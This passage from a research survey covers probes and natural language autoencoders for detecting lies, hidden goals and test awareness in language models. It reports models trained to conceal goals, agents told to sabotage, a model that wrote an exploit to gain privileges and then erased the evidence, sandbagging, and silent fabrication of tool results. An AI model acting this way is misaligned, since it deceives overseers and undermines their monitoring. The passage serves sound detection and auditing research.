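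The proof shows only that such probes exist, and a linear probe may be unable to express most of them. So Farquhar and colleagues tested which probes training finds. They added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews and trained probes on Chinchilla. Accuracy on the reviews' sentiment dropped to 50%, and many of the probes identified the added word perfectly. When they instead inserted a character's opinion, such as "Alice thinks it is positive", the probes predicted that opinion rather than the review's sentiment. The probes may not have represented Alice's beliefs, since a probe could get the same result by detecting whether two words in the prompt matched.

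In a less artificial version, the prompt explained that Alice always gives wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the probes then gave Alice's wrong answer on new texts about companies, and the others gave the right one. These probes differed only in their random starting values, so someone who trained only one would not have known which kind it was.

### Lies unlike the training data

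Training a probe on labels rules out properties unrelated to the label, but not a property that matches the label throughout the training data. In 2025, Kieron Kretschmar and colleagues released Liars' Bench, a benchmark for testing probes on many kinds of lie. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) reports that it contains 72,863 lies and honest responses in seven datasets, all written by the four models under test or by versions of them trained to lie. The table gives the AUROC of the benchmark's own instruction-pair probe for Llama 3.3 70B on six of the datasets.

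| Dataset | What the model lies about | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Convincing game | Itself, in a setting that encourages lying | 1.00 |
| Instructed deception | Facts about the world, in a setting that encourages lying | 0.95 |
| Insider trading | Its own misconduct | 0.93 |
| Gender secret | Whether it knows the user's gender, after training to deny it | 0.45 |
| Harm pressure, choice | The answers to hazardous questions | 0.41 |
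| Harm pressure, knowledge report | Whether it knows the answers to hazardous questions | 0.12 |

A researcher who had only the top three datasets would have thought the probe was excellent. Training on the benchmark itself doesn't fix this. Probes that Al Zami and colleagues trained on one dataset had an average AUROC of 0.983 on that dataset and 0.732 on the others, and 6 of the 30 combinations were worse than guessing. Natarajan and colleagues found that probes trained and tested on the same dataset scored at least 0.993 on nine of ten datasets. Because probes score this high on almost any dataset they were trained on, a near-perfect score there is very weak evidence of what a probe has learned.

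The knowledge dataset is the hardest because the same sentence can be true or false. For example, "I do not know the answer" is a lie only if the model knows the answer. The probe in the table reads layer 20, and its score of 0.12 means it usually ranked honest answers as more deceptive than lies. A probe trained the same way at layer 40 scored 0.936, which looks like a solution.

But a simple rule can achieve most of that score without reading any activations. Of the 139 lies, 125 (89.9%) deny knowing the answer, compared with 135 of the 2,000 honest responses (6.8%). A rule that flags every denial therefore has an AUROC of (1 + 0.899 − 0.068)/2 ≈ 0.916. Al Zami and colleagues removed this shortcut by comparing only replies that used exactly the same sentence, 78 of them lies and 112 honest. The probe's AUROC fell from 0.936 to 0.779. In a null test, 97.5% of random directions scored below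 0.733, so the probe still detected some difference beyond the wording, but much less than its original score suggested.

They also built a direction without using any lies, by contrasting questions that the model can answer with questions that nobody can, each followed by the same scripted denial. On the identical replies, it scored 0.793 for Llama and 0.840 for Mistral, clearly above the random directions. It beat them only narrowly on Qwen and did not beat them on Gemma, where there were only 34 lies. Even the Llama and Mistral results don't prove that the direction measures what the model knows, because the lies and the honest denials answer different questions.

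### Fifteen characters with false beliefs

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, September 2026) is the most thorough test of whether these probes track truth. Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B played 15 characters whose beliefs contradict the facts, including a conspiracy theorist, a wizard from *Harry Potter* and an astronomer who thinks the Sun circles the Earth. Each model answered 1,486 questions twice, once in character and once as a normal assistant, which gave 8,916 responses across the three models. The lead author checked that every assistant answer was right and every in-character answer was wrong.

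The researchers count an answer as a lie if it contradicts what the model consistently says as an assistant. This definition is debatable, because if a model adopts the beliefs of a character it is playing, one could call its answers sincere, and a probe that tracks those beliefs would then be correct. The researchers chose their definition for safety reasons, since the user hears the same falsehood either way.

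The researchers tested eight earlier probes, one of which they also adapted to chat, and most separated true answers from false ones well. But a probe could classify every answer in this data correctly by recognising the system prompt, because all the false answers followed a character's prompt and all the true ones followed the assistant's. As a control, they placed both kinds of answer after the character's prompt. For instance, the conspiracy theorist's prompt now preceded both a claim that the government filmed the Moon landing in Hollywood and a statement that the landing was real.

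This control also reverses two other relationships. With the original prompts, Llama gave the true answer a higher probability than the false one in 83% of pairs, and the true answer was what the assistant was supposed to say. After the character's prompt, the true answer is less likely and goes against the instructions. To find out which of these differences the probes had been using, the researchers built three further datasets, each of which sets truth against one possible confounder:

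- **Likelihood** (200 responses). The model sees a quiz that awards points for wrong answers, and previous rounds in which it mostly gave them. The wrong answer to the next question is then more likely than the right one in every pair.
- **Persona belief** (200 responses). The model plays Nora, who privately thinks that 7 × 6 is 13. The prompt says that the reply may agree or disagree with her, so the right answer contradicts the character's belief but no instruction.
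- **Compliance** (400 responses). The prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets. The right answer, (13), breaks this rule, and the wrong answer, [11], follows it.

The table gives the AUROC for Llama, with each probe described by its training data. A score near 0 means the probe reliably ranks false answers as more truthful than true ones.

| Training data | Original prompts | Shared prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
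|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.07 |
| The same statements in chat format | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.11 |
| Instruction pairs, logistic regression | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| Instruction pairs, main direction of difference | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.07 |
| Role-play with a motive to lie | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.39 |
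| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.14 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| "Are you a helpful AI?", yes or no | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| "Are you being deceptive?", yes or no | 0.20 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.00 | 0.96 |
| New probe | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Every earlier probe failed at least one test. All but one scored below chance on compliance. The exception scored 0.96 on compliance but 0.00 on persona belief. The compliance result doesn't depend on how one defines belief under role-play, because "7 + 6 = 11" is false whatever character the model is playing.

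Many of the scores fell sharply under the shared prompt, often by more on the Gemma models. One instruction-pair probe went from 0.98 to 0.20 on Gemma 3. The "Did you lie?" probe scored 0.33 on Llama under the shared prompt, which can't be explained only by the text being something the model would not have written itself, because the probe scored 0.99 when the researchers put both answers after the assistant's prompt instead.

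Compliance doesn't fully explain the results either. The probe trained on true and false replies to the same prompt had the worst compliance score, 0.03, but still scored 0.90 under the shared prompt, where the true answer also goes against the instructions. The model may represent obeying a rule about brackets differently from staying in character.

The new probe in the last row was trained on simple facts about cities, translations and chemical symbols. Its main novelty is that the training data includes questions with an instruction to answer wrongly. For example, the system prompt tells the model to always answer "No", and the user asks whether oxygen has the symbol O. The training data includes both "Yes" and "No" as replies and labels "Yes" as honest, although the model gives "No" over 99% of the probability. As a result, neither likelihood nor compliance can predict the label across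 the training set. Without these questions, an otherwise similar probe scored 0.89 under the shared prompt and 0.11 on compliance.

Von Klinski and colleagues say the perfect scores on likelihood and compliance are unsurprising, because they designed the training data to produce them. The results on the characters are stronger evidence, since the probe's training data included no role-play. It was the only probe that averaged at least 0.90 on all three models, both with and without the shared prompt, though it wasn't the best in every comparison. Its weakest results were on fictional characters, with an AUROC of 0.69 for the wizard on Gemma 3. All of these tests concern facts that the model states correctly as an assistant, so they don't show whether the probe could detect a lie about the model's own knowledge or goals.

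### A larger and more varied training set

*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, October 2026) reported much better results for probes trained on 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources. The researchers trained mainly on statements that contradict something earlier in the same transcript, which avoided most of the doubt about what the model believed. In many of the transcripts, a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" follows an answer. The answer and the reply to the question can each be honest or deceptive, so a probe can't succeed by treating every "Yes" as a lie. The researchers also balanced the labels and controlled for the length and number of messages.

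They first tested the probes on AI agents that were given a legitimate task and, in some runs, also told to carry out a hidden one. The best probes had an AUROC of 98.7% on one collection of tasks and 98.0% on another, compared with 97.7% and 97.6% for the best language models that monitored the agents' actions without seeing their reasoning. Steps before an agent began the hidden task counted as honest, so it wasn't enough for a probe to detect a secret instruction in the prompt. This is good evidence that the probes can detect sabotage an agent has been told to commit, but weaker evidence that they can detect sabotage a model decides on by itself.

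The more ambitious test compared two models that both deny having a particular hidden goal. Only one of them has it, so the lying model can't be identified from the text. Across eight models trained to have a hidden goal, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues, the AUROC was between 90.4% and 99.7% for five, 81% and 83% for the two with beliefs about the user's gender, and 63% for one that deliberately does badly at maths.

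These scores are far better than those of the earlier detectors, but they need three qualifications:

- A simple baseline did as well. It compares the probabilities that the model itself gives to admitting and denying the lie when asked whether it responded truthfully. Its median AUROC was 91.3%, against 90.8% for the probe. The information was there, but reading it didn't require a probe.
- The researchers kept only lies that a monitor could detect in the model's reasoning, and honest denials that it didn't flag. The probes didn't see this reasoning, but lies that leave no trace in it might be harder to detect.
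- Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that the probe was right about the maths model, which may not believe it has the goal unless an example of the behaviour is in view. With such an example, the AUROC rose to 93%. They may be correct, but without independent knowledge of the belief, the same argument could excuse any miss.

An audit that tests a model with only one group of users can also miss a hidden goal. One model promoted a fictional cloud provider to business customers and behaved normally with free users. The probe caught 94% of the model's false denials to business customers, at a false-positive rate of 2%, but flagged only 2% of the same denials to free users, perhaps because the model has no such goal to hide in that role.

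### One probe or many

Natarajan and colleagues draw a different lesson from the failures of earlier probes. They think deception takes several forms inside a model and that developers should train a probe for the form that worries them most. They trained 2,000 instruction-pair probes on Gemma 2 9B, and the wording of the instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in the probes' performance. Across ten datasets, the standard wording had an average AUROC of 0.689. The best single alternative raised this by 0.032. Choosing the best probe for each dataset from a set that targeted different kinds of deception raised it by 0.108.

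The larger figure is too optimistic because the researchers chose each probe after seeing how it did on the dataset. When they chose using half of a dataset and tested on the rest, the probe that did best on the first half also did best on the second 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance. They also generated test data for 16 kinds of deception, from evasion to forgery. The probe designed for each kind ranked in the top three in 8 cases, compared with about 3 by chance, so matching a probe to the kind of deception helps, but not reliably.

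Confounders may explain some of the apparent variety. In one example, a model plays a Boeing spokesperson under pressure to protect the company. It truthfully answers a question about the 737 MAX, and the standard probe flags the answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe reacts to telling the truth where the role calls for a lie, the same pattern as in the compliance test. A probe with this fault would do well on some datasets and badly on others even if the model represented all deception in the same way. The FIBS results also show that one probe can cover many settings if its training data is varied enough, although its creators didn't compare it with specialised probes for each setting.

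### Testing with reversed confounders

The stress test suggests a procedure for any probe, including one for sentiment:

1. List the properties that go along with the label in the training data, and measure how closely they do. If every lie comes from the same prompt template, the template belongs on the list. Nyoma (2026), in *Rift*, reports an AUROC of 1.0 for probes that transfer between geography, science and history, but acknowledges that all the lies shared a role-play template that the probes may have learned.
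2. For each property, build examples in which it points the opposite way from the label, and confirm that it does.
3. Test the probe on them without retraining. An AUROC near 0 means that it follows the confounder, and one near 0.5 means that it follows neither consistently.
4. If it fails, add reversed examples to the training data and test again on examples that reverse the property in some other way. The new probe, for instance, learned from orders to say "No" and then passed a test about brackets.

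This test can catch a mislabeled probe that control tasks and the necessity check can miss because the probe reads something real that the model uses. But a probe can pass and still depend on the confounder. Suppose its score is t + kc, where t is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and c is 1 for replies that follow instructions and −1 for those that don't. The score is (1 + k)t in the training data, where c equals t, and (1 − k)t in the reversed data, where c equals −t. If k is 2, every ranking flips and the AUROC is 0. If k is 0.9, the AUROC is still 1, although nearly half of the original score came from compliance. The gap between true and false statements has shrunk from 3.8 to 0.2, so a little noise would cause many errors. Researchers should report how far the gap shrinks as well as the AUROC.

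The main limit is that people can reverse only the confounders they have thought of. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored at least 0.99 on likelihood, persona belief and compliance, but only 0.17 on the characters under a shared prompt. Something else caused the low score, and von Klinski and colleagues don't know what.

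## Explanations of activations written in ordinary language

A probe outputs a number, and an SAE outputs latents that somebody has to label. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes what an activation contains in a paragraph of plain English. Anyone can read the paragraph, but it can be fluent and wrong, as with activation oracles. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduced the method and tested it on several of Anthropic's Claude models.

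### From activation to text and back

An NLA consists of two altered copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives an activation h in place of one token in a fixed prompt and writes a description z of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor reads only z and produces a new activation ĥ. Training minimises the average of ‖h − ĥ‖², as in an SAE, but with English text in place of the latents. It has four parts:

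1. **Warm start.** Plain copies of the model write nonsense, because the verbaliser has never seen a middle-layer activation where a word should be. The researchers therefore cut texts off at random points and asked Claude Opus 4.5 which features a model would use to predict the next word. They trained the verbaliser to write these summaries from the activations and the reconstructor to do the reverse. Explained variance reached 0.3–0.4.
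2. **Reinforcement learning.** The verbaliser writes several descriptions of each activation. Those with a smaller reconstruction error earn a higher reward, so the verbaliser becomes more likely to write similar ones.
3. **Updating the reconstructor.** At the same time, the reconstructor learns to rebuild the activations from the new descriptions.
4. **A penalty for drifting.** The training objective also includes the KL divergence between the verbaliser's current word probabilities and those it had after the warm start. This keeps the text close to the style of the original summaries.

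After this training, explained variance was 0.6–0.8. The warm start and the penalty are meant to keep the text readable, because minimizing reconstruction error does not require it to be. In some early runs without a warm start, the text became garbled while explained variance rose.

The two copies could still develop a private code within readable text. To test for this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. Explained variance fell only slightly, so the ordinary meaning of the words carries most of the information. But 20–40% of the variance remains unexplained, and the descriptions have nothing like an attribution graph's error nodes to mark what they leave out.

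### Audits before release

Anthropic's announcement of the method, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), reports that the company used NLAs in its safety audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The NLA's descriptions mentioned the foreign language long before the model used it, which led researchers to look for faulty training data. They found prompts that had been translated into English but were still paired with answers in the original language.

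*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) reports that auditors also used NLAs on an early version of Mythos Preview that had written an exploit to gain extra privileges and then removed the evidence. The NLA descriptions presented the clean-up as an attempt to avoid detection.

The most prominent use of these explanations is to look for signs that a model recognises a test when its output doesn't mention one. Anthropic found such signs in 16% of runs of a test for destructive actions while coding, on 26% of problems in the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and in less than 1% of ordinary conversations.

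These percentages depend on the counting rule. The researchers took descriptions at 50 random tokens in each transcript and flagged the transcript if any of them referred to a test. If descriptions wrongly mentioned a test at 0.5% of tokens, independently, this rule would flag 22% of transcripts (1 − 0.995⁵⁰). Such errors are unlikely to explain the results, because the rate in ordinary conversations was low. But the rule can also miss cases. In a test of whether Opus 4.6 would resort to blackmail, the model stated its suspicion of being tested more often than the NLA detected it, and even the descriptions of neighbouring tokens didn't mention the suspicion. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend using the measure only to compare conditions, not to estimate how strongly a model suspects a test.

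NLAs also helped in the auditing game with the model that secretly tries to please reward models. AI investigators without access to the training data found the hidden motive in 12–15% of runs with an NLA and in under 3% with other tools. The explanations depended heavily on the layer. Those from an NLA trained on a layer just before the model's midpoint mentioned reward models, but those from one trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through mentioned only individual habits. An auditor with only the later NLA would have read many accurate descriptions and had no reason to suspect that the motive was missing.

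Anthropic advises people to read the descriptions for their themes, not for single claims, and to confirm findings by independent methods before fully trusting them. Zhang and Turner (2026), in *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, report that 64% of the Opus 4.6 NLA's claims about themes were true of the text, compared with 24% of its claims about specific details.

### Identifying an activation without explaining it

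A reader can easily spot invented details by checking the transcript. Claims about what the model is doing are harder to check, and *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues that the reconstruction score doesn't test them at all. A description only has to distinguish an activation from others for the activation to be rebuilt from it.

Suppose a description claims that the text is full of words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is choosing to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the claim about the words. If so, deleting the claim about the model's purpose doesn't increase the reconstruction error. Replacing it with a false one, such as that the model is guessing the reader's social class, increases the error only to the extent that the new words move ĥ away from h.

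The best reply comes from the interventions in the original paper. Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", and the NLA's description at the line break mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout the description, along with related words, and ran both versions through the reconstructor. They then steered the model with the difference:

Δ = ĥ_edited − ĥ_original

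h′ = h + α‖h‖ × Δ/‖Δ‖

About half the time, the model now rhymed with "mouse" or "house". This might only show that adding a "mouse" direction makes the word "mouse" more likely. A second experiment avoids that problem. The user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and Opus 4.6 nearly always gave an even number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description produced a vector that made odd answers much more common, and it increased them more than a random vector did. The behaviour itself is fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

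Šekrst and Geld accept that these edits change something that affects the model's choice. They point out that this evidence came from the steering, not the reconstruction score. They also point out that the activation might encode a belief about rewards, a copy of the instructions or just a tendency towards certain answers.

The experiments also test the reconstructor more directly than the original description, a gap that neither side discusses. Even if the verbaliser had invented the remark about rewards, subtracting the two reconstructions would still give a vector from "reward" to "penalty", and adding that vector might still change the answer. A useful control would be to make the same edit where the original claim is known to be false.

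A similar objection applies to the evidence on test awareness. The NLA measure fell or stayed the same when the researchers made test prompts more realistic, and moved as expected when they steered the model towards or away from the idea of being tested. Šekrst and Geld reply that an activation that tracks artificial wording or benchmark formatting would behave the same way. This is convincing for the rewritten prompts but less so for the steering, because the steering vector came from matched prompts, only one of which told the model it was being tested. However, steering may simply have put the idea of a test into the activations, where the NLA then detected it.

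### Good reconstruction from false statements

Zhang and Turner directly tested whether an NLA needs true descriptions. They trained two NLAs on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and changed only the warm start. Claude gave its best guesses about each text for one NLA and had to make false statements related to the text for the other. A language model then judged whether the claims in each NLA's descriptions were true of the text.

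| Warm start | Explained variance before reinforcement learning | Explained variance after | True claims before | True claims after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best guesses | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| False statements | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The NLA that started from false statements reconstructed activations almost as well as the normal one, even though over 99% of its claims were false. Reinforcement learning improved the normal NLA's reconstructions but made its claims less accurate.

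One likely reason is that a little true information is enough to reconstruct much of the activation. Even when told to lie, Claude usually quoted the last word of the text correctly. An NLA trained only on the final paragraph of each summary, which covers that last word, reached an explained variance of 0.67. False claims can also help if they vary with the text in a regular way that the reconstructor learns to use.

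Training removes some kinds of error. When Zhang and Turner added a sentence about the need to destroy Carthage to every summary, the sentence disappeared within 100 training steps. A fixed sentence takes up space without helping the reconstructor tell activations apart, whereas a false claim that changes with the activation can help.

Both NLAs in this experiment were mostly wrong. Anthropic's larger NLAs are more accurate, but the Opus 4.6 NLA had a lower explained variance (0.61) than these two, so ranking the three by explained variance would put the most accurate one last.

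### Measuring unsupported claims

*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) measures how useful a description is separately from how much of it is true. One AI judge sees the description and the source text, splits the description into single claims, and marks each as supported, contradicted or unsupported. The assertion risk is the share of claims that are contradicted or unsupported. Another judge sees only the description and answers questions about the text, such as what its topic is or which of ten continuations is the real one.

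For four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models, assertion risk was between 76% and 93%, yet the judge picked the right continuation at least 96% of the time. In one example, the source text gives a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. A description correctly identified the topic as someone's real name but gave the wrong names, "Kristopher Ellis" and "Tracy Ellzell".

Assertion risk can overstate the problem, because a true claim about the model's own processing would count as unsupported if the source text didn't contain it. This caveat doesn't apply when an explanation gets a name wrong.

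Lek and colleagues then trained NLAs by the standard method on three open models. As explained variance rose, so did an index that combines assertion risk with writing faults, with correlations of 0.78 to 0.96. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found a roughly constant rate of false claims in their Claude models, so the rise may depend on the model or the training set-up. The descriptions also became more informative. Lek and colleagues compared each description with that of a very similar text that had a different answer, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". At the start, the judge gave the right answer about 2 to 3 times as much probability with the matching description as with the other. Within a few hundred updates, the ratio had risen to between 3 and 11.

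The proposed fix, Flow-NLA, changes the reconstructor's task. Suppose an activation of length 1 is equally likely to point right, left, up or down. A description that narrows this to "right or left" is informative, but it doesn't help a reconstructor that must output a single direction. If the reconstructor outputs "right", its squared error is 0 or 4, which averages 2. The average is also 2 without the description, so the verbaliser gets no extra reward for providing the information.

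Flow-NLA also gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation and has it remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies between "right" and "up", the description now helps by ruling out "up". The verbaliser's reward is the sum of this benefit over many noise levels.

| Model | Assertion risk, standard | Assertion risk, Flow-NLA | Questions about the text answered correctly, standard | Flow-NLA |
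|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% | 71.9% | 79.7% | 80.3% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 77.8% | 60.8% | 84.2% | 83.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81.3% | 72.8% | 77.5% | 78.4% |

This is a real improvement with little loss of usefulness, but well over half of the claims remain unsupported. The new reward still doesn't depend on whether a claim is true. Lek and colleagues also caution that differences in how they ran the models make it hard to attribute all of the improvement to the new objective.

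### Tests modelled on audits

Truth about the source text isn't what auditors mainly want from an NLA. Bazzani and Mossing built three tests closer to their needs, using Qwen3-8B:

- **Latent knowledge.** Can a reader of the descriptions tell a blogger's age group, the period in which a book was written, or an essay writer's native language?
- **Influence of a hint.** The model sees 30 multiple-choice questions with the right answer marked by a black square, then one with a wrong answer marked. When it gets the last question wrong, can a judge tell from the description whether the mark was to blame? The researchers know the answer because they also ran the question without the mark.
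- **Silent fabrication.** The model has to look up a fact with a broken tool, and it makes one up without saying so. Does the description reveal this, for instance by mentioning "mock license records"?

On latent knowledge, Qwen3-8B was more accurate with the NLA's descriptions than with the text for almost all of the 32 ways of asking the question. This is good evidence that the descriptions contain information the model doesn't output when asked. However, Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the text alone, so an auditor with a stronger model would have needed the NLA less. Someone auditing the strongest available model has no stronger model to use.

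The fabrication test had a false-positive rate of only about 1% on honest transcripts, but its results varied too much between training runs to be used for comparing different NLAs.

Every score Bazzani and Mossing tracked improved during the first 100 training steps. After that, reconstruction kept improving but some scores fell. Descriptions became worse at revealing when a book was written and at naming a plausible method behind the model's answers to maths problems. Scores for the hint and the blogger's age stayed flat, while others, including one for finding a secret word, kept rising for most of training. Some scores probably fell because a description has limited space, and training fills it with whatever most helps to rebuild the activation. A developer who chose the version with the best reconstruction would therefore get one that had become worse at some audit tasks.

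The researchers also tried rewarding true claims. A judge scored each description from 1 to 9 by comparing it with the text and several possible continuations. When they used this reward throughout training, false claims became rarer mainly because the descriptions became vague. For a notice about a Korean language event at Cornell, the ordinary NLA had named two wrong universities, while the new one mentioned a "likely university setting". Using the reward only for the last 50 steps worked better. It made checkable claims substantially more accurate and did little harm elsewhere, although the NLA became less sensitive to concepts the researchers had injected into the model.

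This reward does not address Šekrst and Geld's objection. The judge had instructions to ignore claims it couldn't check, including any about the model's inner state. Training could therefore make an NLA's claims about the text, which the auditor can already read, more trustworthy without making its claims about the model more accurate.

### What a reader of the transcript already knows

An NLA can produce true and relevant descriptions that add no information beyond the transcript. *Would this change your answer?* found that NLAs did not help models predict the effects of prompt edits. Claude Opus 4.8 had an AUROC of 0.814 with the transcript alone and 0.808 when it also had an NLA. GPT-5.5's score changed by a similarly small amount, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell from 0.793 to 0.654.

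A judge found at least one clue in the descriptions that supported the proposed cause in 47% of cases where the edit mattered and in 30% where it didn't. But adding these clues to the transcript-only prediction raised its AUROC by just 0.001, so nearly all of their information was already in the conversation.

Some descriptions misled the predictor. Gemma-3-27B once requested data on a Twitch channel called "xqc", which the user had never mentioned. It had copied the name from the default setting of another tool in the prompt. The NLA's descriptions at that point were about listing famous streamers, which was plausible because xQc is one. The predictor then predicted that changing the default would make no difference, but changing it stopped the request. Without the NLA, the predictor had leaned towards the right answer.

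The same researchers questioned whether NLAs had been necessary in Anthropic's case studies. They described four of the behaviours to Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5, whose training data predate the NLA paper, and asked for possible causes. In every case, the cause the NLA had suggested was among the first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. The researchers knew the causes when they wrote the descriptions, which may have made guessing easier. A list of guesses also doesn't show which one is right, so an NLA could still help choose between them.

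### Checking a description

These results suggest three checks, which the case of the unexpected Russian answers can illustrate.

Before looking at any NLA output, the auditor should give the transcript to a capable model and ask for several explanations of the behaviour. If the list already includes "the model thinks the user is Russian", an NLA output with the same explanation supports an existing idea rather than revealing a new one. For a measurement such as test awareness, a model that sees only the transcripts should answer the same question the NLA is used to answer, on the same transcripts, including ordinary conversations.

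The next step is to mark every claim that can be compared with the text and report the share that is wrong. Šekrst and Geld recommend listing these claims separately from claims about the model's purposes, so that readers don't trust one kind because the other is accurate. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims recurring over several tokens are more often true. However, recurrence is weaker evidence than it looks, because neighbouring activations have much in common and the same verbaliser describes them all.

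Testing the remaining claims requires an intervention, and the easiest is to edit the prompt. The Russian answer came in a conversation that mentioned vodka, so the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". The model still answered in Russian, which ruled out that word as the sole cause.

If no edit to the prompt can test a claim, Šekrst and Geld suggest editing the claim in the description and rebuilding the activation from the edited text. If the rebuilt activation barely changes, the reconstruction score is not evidence for the claim. If it does change, the auditor can steer the model with the difference between the two reconstructions and see whether its behaviour changes as the claim predicts. As controls, the auditor should also steer with random vectors of the same length and make the same edit on transcripts where the claim is false. An audit report should list a claim as a hypothesis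 until it has passed such a test.
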